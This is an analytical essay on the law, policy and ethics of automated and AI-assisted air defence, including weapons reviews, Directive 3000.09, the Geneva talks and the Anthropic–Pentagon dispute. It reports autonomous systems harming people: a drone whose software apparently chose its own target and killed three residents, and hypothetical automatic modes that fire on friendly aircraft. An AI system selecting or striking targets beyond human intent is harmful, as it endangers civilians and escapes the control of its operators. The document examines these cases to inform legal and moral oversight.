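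China's account is broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention weapons. The Straits Times relies on Bessent's interview for the agreement on military decisions and quotes no written text. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and that the White House had not answered a request for further comment on the agreement by publication. If the two governments wrote nothing down, each could later dispute what it had promised.

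Bessent's wording also leaves it unclear whether the agreement would allow automatic air defence. If people must take part in "any" military decision, a ship's gun in automatic mode might break the agreement, unless switching on the mode counts as taking part. If the limit covers only "major" actions, shooting down one drone is almost certainly allowed, but an automatic strike on a launcher in another country probably isn't. Bessent described an agreement between Trump and Xi, which would not bind Russia, the country NATO is most concerned about.

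A channel for talking after an incident may help more than a general promise. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, have worked on a dialogue in which the two countries can notify each other of AI-related threats. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which governments would share information about the systems they deploy. Neither measure could stop an exchange of fire that lasts less than a minute, but both could help leaders accept that the first shot was a mistake, provided their own automatic systems had not already returned fire.

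## What does the law require before a machine may open fire?

The agreement Bessent described is political. The binding rules on when forces may fire are much older, and they put duties on states and on the people who plan and order attacks. No general treaty rule requires a person to approve each shot, and "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not universally agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out.

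The rules for opening fire depend first on whether there is an armed conflict. If there is, the law of war governs each engagement. In peacetime, human rights law and aviation law leave much less room to use force. An automatic mode that is lawful in war may therefore be unlawful in peacetime, so someone has to decide which law applies before switching it on.

### In armed conflict

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye has joined it, and the United States accepts many of its basic rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Launching an interceptor at an enemy aircraft is therefore legally an attack.

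Under the rule of distinction in Articles 48 and 52, forces may attack only military objectives. An enemy missile clearly qualifies, but an airliner on a normal flight does not. When there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian. This presumption makes "weapons free" legally risky in airspace that airliners use, because that status lets crews fire at unidentified tracks. An automatic rule that treats a missing friendly reply as sufficient evidence to fire carries the same risk.

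The treaty doesn't say how certain a commander must be. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for Danish policymakers, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) recommend giving commanders enough information about an AI tool's training, testing and risks to meet that standard. This information should include the mix of tracks in the training data, which affects what a "90% hostile" score means.

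Article 51 adds a proportionality rule, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In air defence, most of that harm comes from debris and from interceptors that miss. The rule is hard to apply here because much of the benefit of stopping a missile may be the civilian lives saved, and the text is unclear on whether these count as a military advantage. Some lawyers also doubt that the rule protects the defender's own civilians. But Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, so a commander can't ignore debris even if the proportionality rule doesn't cover those civilians.

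Article 57 turns these principles into precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For operations in the air, the article also requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses.

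Which precautions are "feasible" depends partly on the time available. The law doesn't expect a crew with 34 seconds to make the checks that a crew with ten minutes can. But people have days or weeks to prepare the conditions for an automatic response, so they can reasonably be expected to study civil air routes, test the classifier and work out where debris would fall. The duty to cancel is harder to carry out in advance. If an airliner strays into the area after the commander has activated the mode, somebody must be able to notice and stop the system, or the conditions must already exclude the airliner. An expiry time and a limit on launches also help, because they force people to look at the facts again.

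### In peacetime

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, with an exception in Article 51 for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The defender's response must be necessary and proportionate to the attack. States and lawyers disagree about how serious an incident must be to count as an armed attack, and a single unarmed drone crossing the border probably does not. But a state controls its own airspace, and the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, bars foreign military or pilotless aircraft from entering it without permission. Removing an intruder therefore needs less justification than attacking the country that sent it.

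Human rights law protects people in the aircraft and on the ground. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows officials to use force that may kill only when it is "absolutely necessary", such as to defend someone from unlawful violence. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to the planning of an operation as well as to the soldiers' decision to fire. The designers of an automatic response would probably face the same scrutiny. They could more easily justify firing without human approval at a missile that arrives in seconds than at a drone that takes eight minutes. Article 2 also requires a state to take reasonable steps against a real and immediate threat to life that it knows about, so letting the drone continue may itself breach the article.

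Under Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and an interception must not endanger the people on board. States added the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. It preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, which leaves room to argue that a state may act in self-defence against a hijacked airliner used as a weapon. The article does not protect military aircraft. Its wording makes no exception for pilotless civil aircraft, although its main purpose is to protect the people on board.

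National law may forbid what international law allows. In 2005, Germany passed a law allowing its armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner if this was the only way to save people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down on 15 February 2006. It held that killing innocent passengers to save others would treat them as objects and violate their human dignity, even if they were likely to die anyway. The court also doubted that officials on the ground could learn enough in time about what was happening on board. It found that shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers, or nobody, would not violate human dignity, but that the law still exceeded the federal government's powers over the armed forces. The court did not decide what would apply in war.

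The law on these powers has since changed. In 2012 the court accepted that the armed forces could use military weapons in a disaster within Germany, under strict conditions. In 2013 it ruled that in a disaster affecting more than one German state, only the full federal cabinet could order such a deployment, even in an emergency. The cabinet may not have time to meet before an airliner reaches a city.

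This means a German pilot or battery may have to refuse a peacetime order that another NATO ally could lawfully carry out. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a similar law in 2008. A network that sends each task to the best-placed launcher must therefore account for which nation owns the launcher and what that nation's law forbids.

### One drone heading for a city

Suppose a one-way attack drone is flying towards a city at 40 metres per second. It is over empty fields, 20 km from the suburbs, so the defenders have 500 seconds before it arrives there.

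| Decision | In armed conflict | In peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a lawful target? | Yes, if feasible checks indicate an enemy military drone | Depends on the danger, the owner and national law |
| What if the owner is unknown? | Keep checking while time allows, and presume that a normally civilian aircraft is civilian | Contact neighbours and air traffic control while preparing to stop it |
| Where should the defenders fire? | Over the fields, if possible | Over the fields, if possible |
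| May a machine fire without approval? | Possibly, with suitable conditions and a way to stop it | Hard to justify with 500 seconds available |
| May they hit the launch site? | Yes, if it is a military objective and the expected civilian harm is not excessive | Only if the strike meets the conditions for self-defence |

In war, the crew can check the drone's type and origin, confirm that no friendly drone is due and send an interceptor while the incoming drone is still over the fields. A crew that waited without good reason until the drone was above homes might break the duty to minimise civilian harm. In peacetime, the drone might be a stray Ukrainian one, as in the Lithuanian example, but the danger from a live warhead can still justify stopping it.

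Debris can change the answer if the crew misses its chance over the fields. Assume that an interception above the suburbs would kill 0.2 people on average, a warhead that reached the centre would kill six, and an unarmed decoy that crashed there would kill 0.1. An interception reduces the expected deaths when:

6w + 0.1 × (1 − w) > 0.2

Here w is the chance that the drone carries a warhead, and the calculation assumes the interceptor always hits. Firing saves lives on average if w is above about 1.7%. Over the fields, where the expected toll might be 0.01, firing reduces expected deaths even if the drone is certainly a decoy. The law doesn't prescribe this formula, which compares only deaths, while proportionality in war compares civilian harm with military advantage. But a commander who had never estimated where debris would fall would struggle to show that the decision was reasonable.

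### Reviewing weapons before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by that article but has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes this legal review from two other American procedures, testing to establish what a system can do and a review in which senior officials check certain autonomous weapons against policy. All three rely on much of the same evidence.

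Article 36 is hard to apply to decision support because software that ranks tracks doesn't destroy anything. Trabucco and Larsen consider the application of weapons reviews to such software a pressing legal concern. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A state would then have to review the program that determines where a launcher fires as well as the launcher itself. Taken too far, though, this approach would also cover every radar display and weather forecast that influences an engagement. A workable test would be whether a plausible software error could change which object the crew attacks. Threat-ranking software would meet this test, but software that schedules maintenance would not.

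Updating a model after its review causes a further problem. Wood and Hamilton explain that armies have good reasons to retrain on recent battlefield data, and that even small changes to the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing can take longer than producing the next version. If engineers retrain a drone classifier every week, and testing takes three weeks and the legal review another ten days, four newer versions will exist by the time the lawyers approve the first.

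Wood and Hamilton propose placing military legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to advise them during development. Problems would then be found before engineers had built several versions on top of them. But the companies could decide whether to take the advice, and an adviser who helped shape a weapon would be badly placed to approve it, so someone independent should still make the final decision.

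Engineers can also reduce the number of reviews by letting the classifier block launches but never start them. Retraining the classifier then can't add targets that the measured conditions exclude, so lawyers could approve those conditions for use even if the classifier blocks nothing.

U.S. defence secretary Pete Hegseth wants faster legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. A memo he signed on 28 September 2026 sets a target of ten days, counted from when reviewers receive the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, would avoid extensive review. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Hegseth later issued a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected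 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed. Ten days may be enough to review a gun with a new mount, but reviewers of a learned classifier need good test results before the ten days begin.

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same drone detector to an army and a civilian airport, the exclusion does not cover the airport's use. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Denmark's armed forces evaluate new AI command systems against an EU checklist for trustworthy AI, which a state can choose to do even where the Act does not apply.

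### Who answers for an unlawful shot

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when a soldier exceeds orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I applies this rule in war, and general international law does so in peacetime. Iran says an operator fired at flight 752 without the required permission, but that does not free Iran from responsibility. A state is also responsible when software launches the weapon, because its forces chose and activated the system.

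Enforcement is slow. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice over flight 752 in 2023. In January 2024 they complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization that Iran had broken Article 3 *bis*.

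Individual criminal responsibility is narrower. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, most war crimes require intent and knowledge. A commander who shoots down an airliner, reasonably but wrongly believing it is a bomber, has probably not committed a war crime. Command responsibility makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. This rule is hard to apply to an automatic launch, because software can't commit a crime for which the commander could answer.

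Commanders can still be held responsible for their own decisions. An officer who knowingly sets a launcher to fire at airliners may commit a crime directly. One who leaves automatic mode on after repeated reports of false tracks may break national military law through negligence, even if prosecutors could not prove intent before an international court. Investigators need records of who approved the conditions for firing, who activated the mode and what these people knew. Engineers and officials may also bear moral blame, even if no court could convict them.

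### What the American directive allows

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy, not a statute. It prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks notes. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

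The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. In a semi-autonomous system, an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of them. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft doesn't. An officer who orders a battery to destroy the six drones on the screen has therefore selected its targets, but if the order is to destroy every drone of that model until morning, the battery selects them and is autonomous for that purpose.

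Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The most important exemption for air defence covers supervised systems that engage "materiel targets" in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These systems may protect installations with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board. The directive doesn't define either kind of attack, but a saturation attack sends more weapons than the defence can handle one at a time.

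The Department of Defense's earlier wording covered static defence of manned installations and onboard defence of manned platforms. The 2023 version broadens this by adding networked defence, so a launcher may be some distance from the base or ship it protects. The earlier text ruled out selecting humans as targets, while the current one allows only materiel targets. Neither wording makes clear whether a crewed fighter, which is equipment with a person inside, is a permitted target. Human Rights Watch (2023) also noticed that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator", but this matters little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

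The following readings apply the text to typical cases. They assume that no earlier approval covers the system.

| Use | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| A person selects each target, and the system has no autonomous mode | No |
| A supervised automatic gun defends a crewed ship from missiles | No |
| Supervised automatic interceptors defend a base from a rocket barrage | No |
| A system automatically jams drones without lethal or physical force | No, if it meets the rules for non-lethal weapons |
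| Automatic interceptors defend a city with no military installation | Probably, because a city is not clearly an "installation" |
| An automatic system strikes the launch site | Yes |

An exempt system skips only the senior review. The services must still test it, review its legality, train its operators and give them clear controls. Commanders may not use it outside the exemption without specific approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

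Supervision means that operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may be after the first shot. In the time budget's example of a missile flying at 500 metres per second, the supervisor has no time to prevent the first interceptor launch but might prevent a second. That may be enough if the target is a cheap rocket over open ground. If the target could be an airliner, even the first interceptor could cause unacceptable damage, so a system that leaves the supervisor no time to stop it shouldn't count as supervised just because it has a stop button.

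Under the directive, a modified version of an approved weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. Developers must retest changed software and show that they can quickly correct unintended behaviour. The directive sets no threshold for how much retraining counts as substantial. A commander could set a measurable one, for example by requiring a new review if the rate of false "hostile" labels on a fixed set of test tracks rises by a tenth.

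### Changes in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. Trump signed it on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. Wood and Hamilton still used the existing review as their main example on 23 September. In October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* described the required update but still gave the directive's existing definition. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, be controllable and respect the chain of command, but it doesn't specify when a person must approve a shot.

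American targeting doctrine has also changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 that anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. The revision adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine covers target selection across the armed forces, so it shows the direction of official thinking but does not itself authorise a Patriot battery to fire automatically.

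The rules depend on people following them. In an October 2026 audit, the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Officials would need that monitoring to discover that a retrained model no longer behaves as reviewers expected. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but only three of the ten authorised posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division were filled in February.

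### The Red Cross position and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same way as the Pentagon. The ICRC emphasises that the user doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Phalanx in automatic mode would meet this definition even though it contains no modern AI.

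The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its law director, Cordula Droege, said that not every autonomous weapon needs a ban, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). In 2021, the ICRC proposed limiting the weapons that are not banned to targets that are military by nature, restricting where and for how long they operate, and ensuring that people can intervene in time. A supervised gun that fires only at incoming missiles near a ship could probably meet those limits. A learned classifier that starts engagements over a city would be more likely to fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons. Crewed aircraft raise the same difficulty here as under the American directive.

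A Russian drone strike on 6 July 2026 shows what the ICRC wants to prevent. Hindustan Times, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent drones without a radio link towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One drone's software apparently selected propane tanks as its target, but the drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators learned this from an unencrypted computer in the wreckage. The airframe alone would not have told them, because the same model could have attacked a target that a person had selected. Treaty inspectors would have a similar problem with an air defence turret, because the hardware looks the same whether or not the software needs an operator's approval to fire.

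Parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Their review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call to negotiate an instrument.

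The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. According to Rabechault and Zamora's *'A moral red line'?*, France takes a position between these, rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepting "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's appropriate control, a category that could include automatic air defence.

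The Geneva decision creates no new limit on defensive systems. If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, it will apply only to states that accept it, so allies in the same air defence network could have different obligations. A non-binding text could still influence national weapons reviews. In either case, the wording on supervision and crewed aircraft would matter more to air defence than the word "autonomous".

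Rules limited to autonomous weapons would also leave out most decision support. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told Rabechault and Zamora that the agenda was "very narrow" because it excluded much of the AI that armed forces use to generate targets. A future treaty might not cover an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds, although Article 57 would still require that officer to do everything feasible to verify the target.

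## Who is morally responsible when a machine fires in defence?

A crew can act lawfully and still deserve moral blame. Most of the moral debate about autonomous weapons concerns machines that choose which people to kill. Air defence systems mostly destroy objects, so only part of that debate applies to them.

### Is defence morally different from attack?

Bode and Watts (2021) write in *Meaning-less Human Control* that air defence usually escapes criticism because people assume it operates within strict limits. There is also a moral case for treating it differently. The target is usually a missile or a drone, and nobody dies when an interceptor destroys one over open ground. The aim is to protect people who are in danger through no fault of their own, and the commander of a defended area has a duty to protect them. Delay can also kill them, because the missile lands if a crew has 34 seconds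 to decide and takes 40 to make sure. An article in *War on the Rocks* gives ship self-defence as a case that can work better without a human in the loop.

In *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity*, Chierici wants a person to confirm each identification except in "extreme point-defence scenarios", meaning the last-moment defence of one place. He thinks it may be fairly easy for software to tell a weapon flying at five times the speed of sound from an airliner, but warns that training data may contain too few examples of such weapons, which would make the software less reliable.

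The duty to protect supports an automatic response only when waiting would lead to deaths. Some cases are hard because this duty does not settle whom the defenders may endanger while protecting others.

Destroying a crewed aircraft usually kills someone. On most accounts of self-defence, an enemy bomber crew flying to attack is a legitimate target. A defecting pilot or a friendly crew with a broken transponder is attacking nobody, but may have the same speed and heading as the bomber. The passengers on a hijacked airliner threaten no one either, even if the hijacker does.

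Falling debris can shift the danger from one group to another. Suppose a missile is heading for a barracks, and intercepting it would scatter debris over a housing estate. The defenders would be protecting soldiers, who accepted some risk when they enlisted, by endangering families who did not. If the missile were heading for the estate itself, the defenders could justify the risk from debris much more easily, because the interception might also save the people it endangered.

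### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over responsibility. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

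This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use, because neither party can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and the owner did nothing wrong. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible.

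A drone classifier that engineers freeze after testing differs somewhat from Matthias's lift, because its rules no longer change. Weekly retraining would make it more like the lift. But Matthias also points out that people cannot inspect what a neural network has learned or failed to learn, and can only test its behaviour. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends partly on how well the tests cover the objects the classifier will meet.

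Matthias also gives the example of a lung cancer detection program whose designers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. He thinks nobody can fairly blame them for the false alarms if they disclosed this limitation. An air defence designer who makes the same choice is harder to excuse, because a false alarm may kill an innocent crew. Even if the designer could not foresee that particular mistake, he or she chose which kind of mistake the system would make more often.

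In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses the responsibility gap to argue against deploying highly autonomous weapons. He imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who warned the buyer of the risk and could not predict the decision, or the commander, who did not control it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Yet Sparrow holds that someone must answer for each death in war, or we treat our enemies "like vermin". He adds that courts cannot deter war crimes if nobody can identify the person responsible. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to bear the blame themselves.

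By Sparrow's own account, this argument does not apply to most automatic air defence. He considered the autonomous weapons of 2007 similar to long-range artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A system that applies a rule based on speed and course fits that description. But Sparrow also saw that a version of the problem arises when a person makes the final decision relying on an AI's "friend or foe" label.

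Several replies try to close the gap:

- Commanders remain responsible because they chose to activate the system. This works well when they know its error rate. If nobody has measured the rate, activating the system may itself be the fault.
- Designers are responsible for limits they neglected or concealed, though this does not cover mistakes that careful work could not have prevented.
- A state can pay compensation and explain what happened, as the law already requires in many cases. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Paying does not identify anyone who did wrong.
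- Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a sufficiently senior person agrees to answer for whatever the machine does. That person would have a strong motive to ask hard questions before signing. But agreeing to take the blame is not the same as being at fault.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. For air defence, the replies about commanders and designers seem to cover most cases, as long as somebody understood the system well enough to choose responsibly.

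### Can a person control a shot hours before it happens?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give two conditions for morally significant control. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may lack the information or the options to change anything, and that control need not be exercised at the moment of the shot.

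Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts, so its behaviour should change if the facts change in a way that matters morally. The illustrative rule for a base under rocket fire can be tested this way. A commander activates it at 22:00, and it expires at 06:00.

| What happens overnight | What the commander would want | What the system does |
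|---|---|---|
| An airliner strays over the base | Hold fire | Holds fire, because the airliner is too slow |
| A friendly fighter with a dead transponder returns at 320 m/s | Hold fire | Fires, unless the crew has labelled the fighter friendly |
| Families take shelter under the likely interception point | Intercept elsewhere, if possible | Intercepts in the same place |

The rule fails in the second and third rows. Even its success with the airliner is fragile, because the system responds only to speed and has no information about passengers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so failed when shown a husky in snow. The base's rule would fail in a similar way if somebody lowered its speed limit.

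People can change the surroundings as well as improve the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The equivalent in air defence is to close the airspace to airliners before activating the rule.

The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Their position is often compared to that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of steering at the moment of the crash but chose to drink earlier.

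The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Otherwise, programmers may know a system's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it without knowing those limits. Something like this seems to have happened before the 2003 Tornado loss, when testers knew of Patriot's fault but the crews' training did not cover it. The commander who signs the base's rule should know about the fighter in the second row before going to bed.

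In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) compares a rule set in advance to the instructions that patients write for their medical care in case they can no longer decide. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" after working with the system in trials and exercises. For very fast systems, engineers would slow the simulation down so that people could think through each decision. The comparison is imperfect because patients mainly accept risks to themselves, while a commander's directive also puts other people at risk. The commander therefore owes those people more care than patients need to take when consenting for themselves.

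Bode and Watts put much more weight on control at the moment of use. They want operators to understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and to be able to question the machine's choice. Applied strictly, this last condition would seem to rule out a ship's gun that leaves its crew only a few seconds to react. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept that gun if people had prepared well for its use. Their view suits the last few seconds of a missile attack better, but it also makes it easier for an organisation to claim that it exercised control earlier, so the organisation needs evidence of its preparation.

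### The operator who could not check

If an officer approves a shot because the display labelled the target hostile, and the target turns out to be an airliner, the officer is the easiest person to blame because the log records who approved the shot. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air defence systems, conclude that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles" and unintentionally sets them up to fail.

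Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, makes a similar point in Military Times about the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It stopped so often with meaningless error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal, even though a person had to confirm each treatment.

Whether the officer deserves blame depends on the evidence available and the time to use it. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody would blame the technician. If an officer had only a label and four seconds, responsibility belongs mainly to the people who designed the job that way.

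The officer still has some duties before the shift begins. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to, and that designers must make this check possible. If an officer discovers in a rehearsal that there is no way to question a label and takes the watch without telling anyone, the officer shares the blame for what follows.

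### The people who fit the system into a unit

The people who connect a system to the unit's other equipment and procedures work between its designers and its crew. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) calls them integrators, a group that includes project managers, systems engineers, interface specialists and lawyers. An earlier version, *Integrators at War* (2025), notes that after a failure people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error", which leaves integrators out. Both versions concern AI advice on whether to go to war, so they apply to air defence only by analogy.

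The analogy is still useful. Before the 2003 accident that killed Lieutenant White, for example, somebody needed to examine how Patriot's automatic mode and the launchers' standby setting interacted, and warn the crews.

According to Müller and colleagues, integrators should first ask whether the system suits the job, then document its limits, train its users, log its inputs and outputs, and prepare a way to shut it down. In an air defence unit, this would include testing the classifier on local air traffic and explaining to the crew what a 90% score means for that traffic.

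Integrators may have little power to insist on any of this. Müller and colleagues warn that senior users can overrule integrators, or dismiss those who are outside consultants. If a commander ignores an integrator's written warning, the commander takes on much of the responsibility for the result. An integrator who knew of the danger and said nothing remains partly responsible.

### Fewer missiles or fewer mistakes?

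In a hypothetical case, 100 missiles and 1,000 harmless objects enter a defended area over several months, and each missile that gets through kills three people on average. The commander can require a human check, which is slower, or use an automatic mode, which makes more mistakes.

| | Human check | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that get through | 20 | 5 |
| Deaths from those missiles | 60 | 15 |
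| Harmless objects hit | 1 | 5 |
| Total deaths if those objects are empty drones | 60 | 15 |
| Total deaths if they are two-seat fighters and both crew die | 62 | 25 |
| Expected total deaths if one in ten is an airliner with 150 people and the rest are empty drones | 75 | 90 |

Someone who judges actions by their consequences would favour whichever choice leads to fewer deaths, which is automatic mode unless each mistake kills more than about 11 people on average. In the last row, the result changes once airliners make up more than 7.5% of the objects hit by mistake. They should also count later effects, such as retaliation for a destroyed airliner or pilots refusing to fly near the battery.

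On a rights-based view, it matters who does the killing and what the defenders owe each person. The attacker kills the people a missile hits, but the defenders kill the passengers on an airliner they shoot down. Many people therefore think the 37 lives saved in the row with the fighters are not enough on their own to justify automatic mode. But the people under the missiles also have a claim to protection. A total ban on risking innocent lives would rule out the human check too, because defenders using it still hit one harmless object.

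In a more workable version, the defenders must be able to justify the risk to each person exposed to it. Residents who sometimes fly from the local airport might accept automatic mode because it also protects their homes, but passengers crossing from another country would bear the risk and get none of the protection.

Both views support automatic fire when the objects hit by mistake are empty drones and the debris falls on open ground. Under both, the case in the last row would be objectionable if the commander could have closed the airspace or required approval before firing on anything that might be an airliner. The experiments on rushed approval suggest that the human check is worthwhile only if the officer has independent evidence to use.

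### Limits set by AI developers

A company that supplies an AI model may refuse to let armed forces use it in some weapons. The American AI company Anthropic restricted the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Missile defence became a test of how far the restriction on autonomous weapons went.

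Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that in December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Futurism, citing the Washington Post, says the question was about a nuclear-armed missile and quotes a defence official's version of the answer: "You could call us and we'd work it out."

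The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence. According to The Republic, Michael later said the dispute followed a debate about AI in Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence programme.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence work. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August 2026, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation made under a different law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the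 law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

Developers often know a model's weaknesses better than its buyers do, which gives them a moral reason to set limits and explain them. But a commander who relies on the model needs to know beforehand which tasks it won't perform, because a crew can't negotiate with a supplier while a missile is in the air. An exception to those limits for missile defence would need to be as precise as a firing rule and state whether it covers crewed aircraft.

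## What do NATO's present rules say about AI in air defence?

NATO's published policies on AI and air defence commit the allies to using AI responsibly, but they do not state when software may start an engagement. If NATO has set such limits, they are probably in secret orders and plans. A change that took effect in August 2026 gave commanders and pilots over the Baltic states more freedom to fire, but it did not delegate authority to machines.

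### What NATO publishes and what it keeps secret

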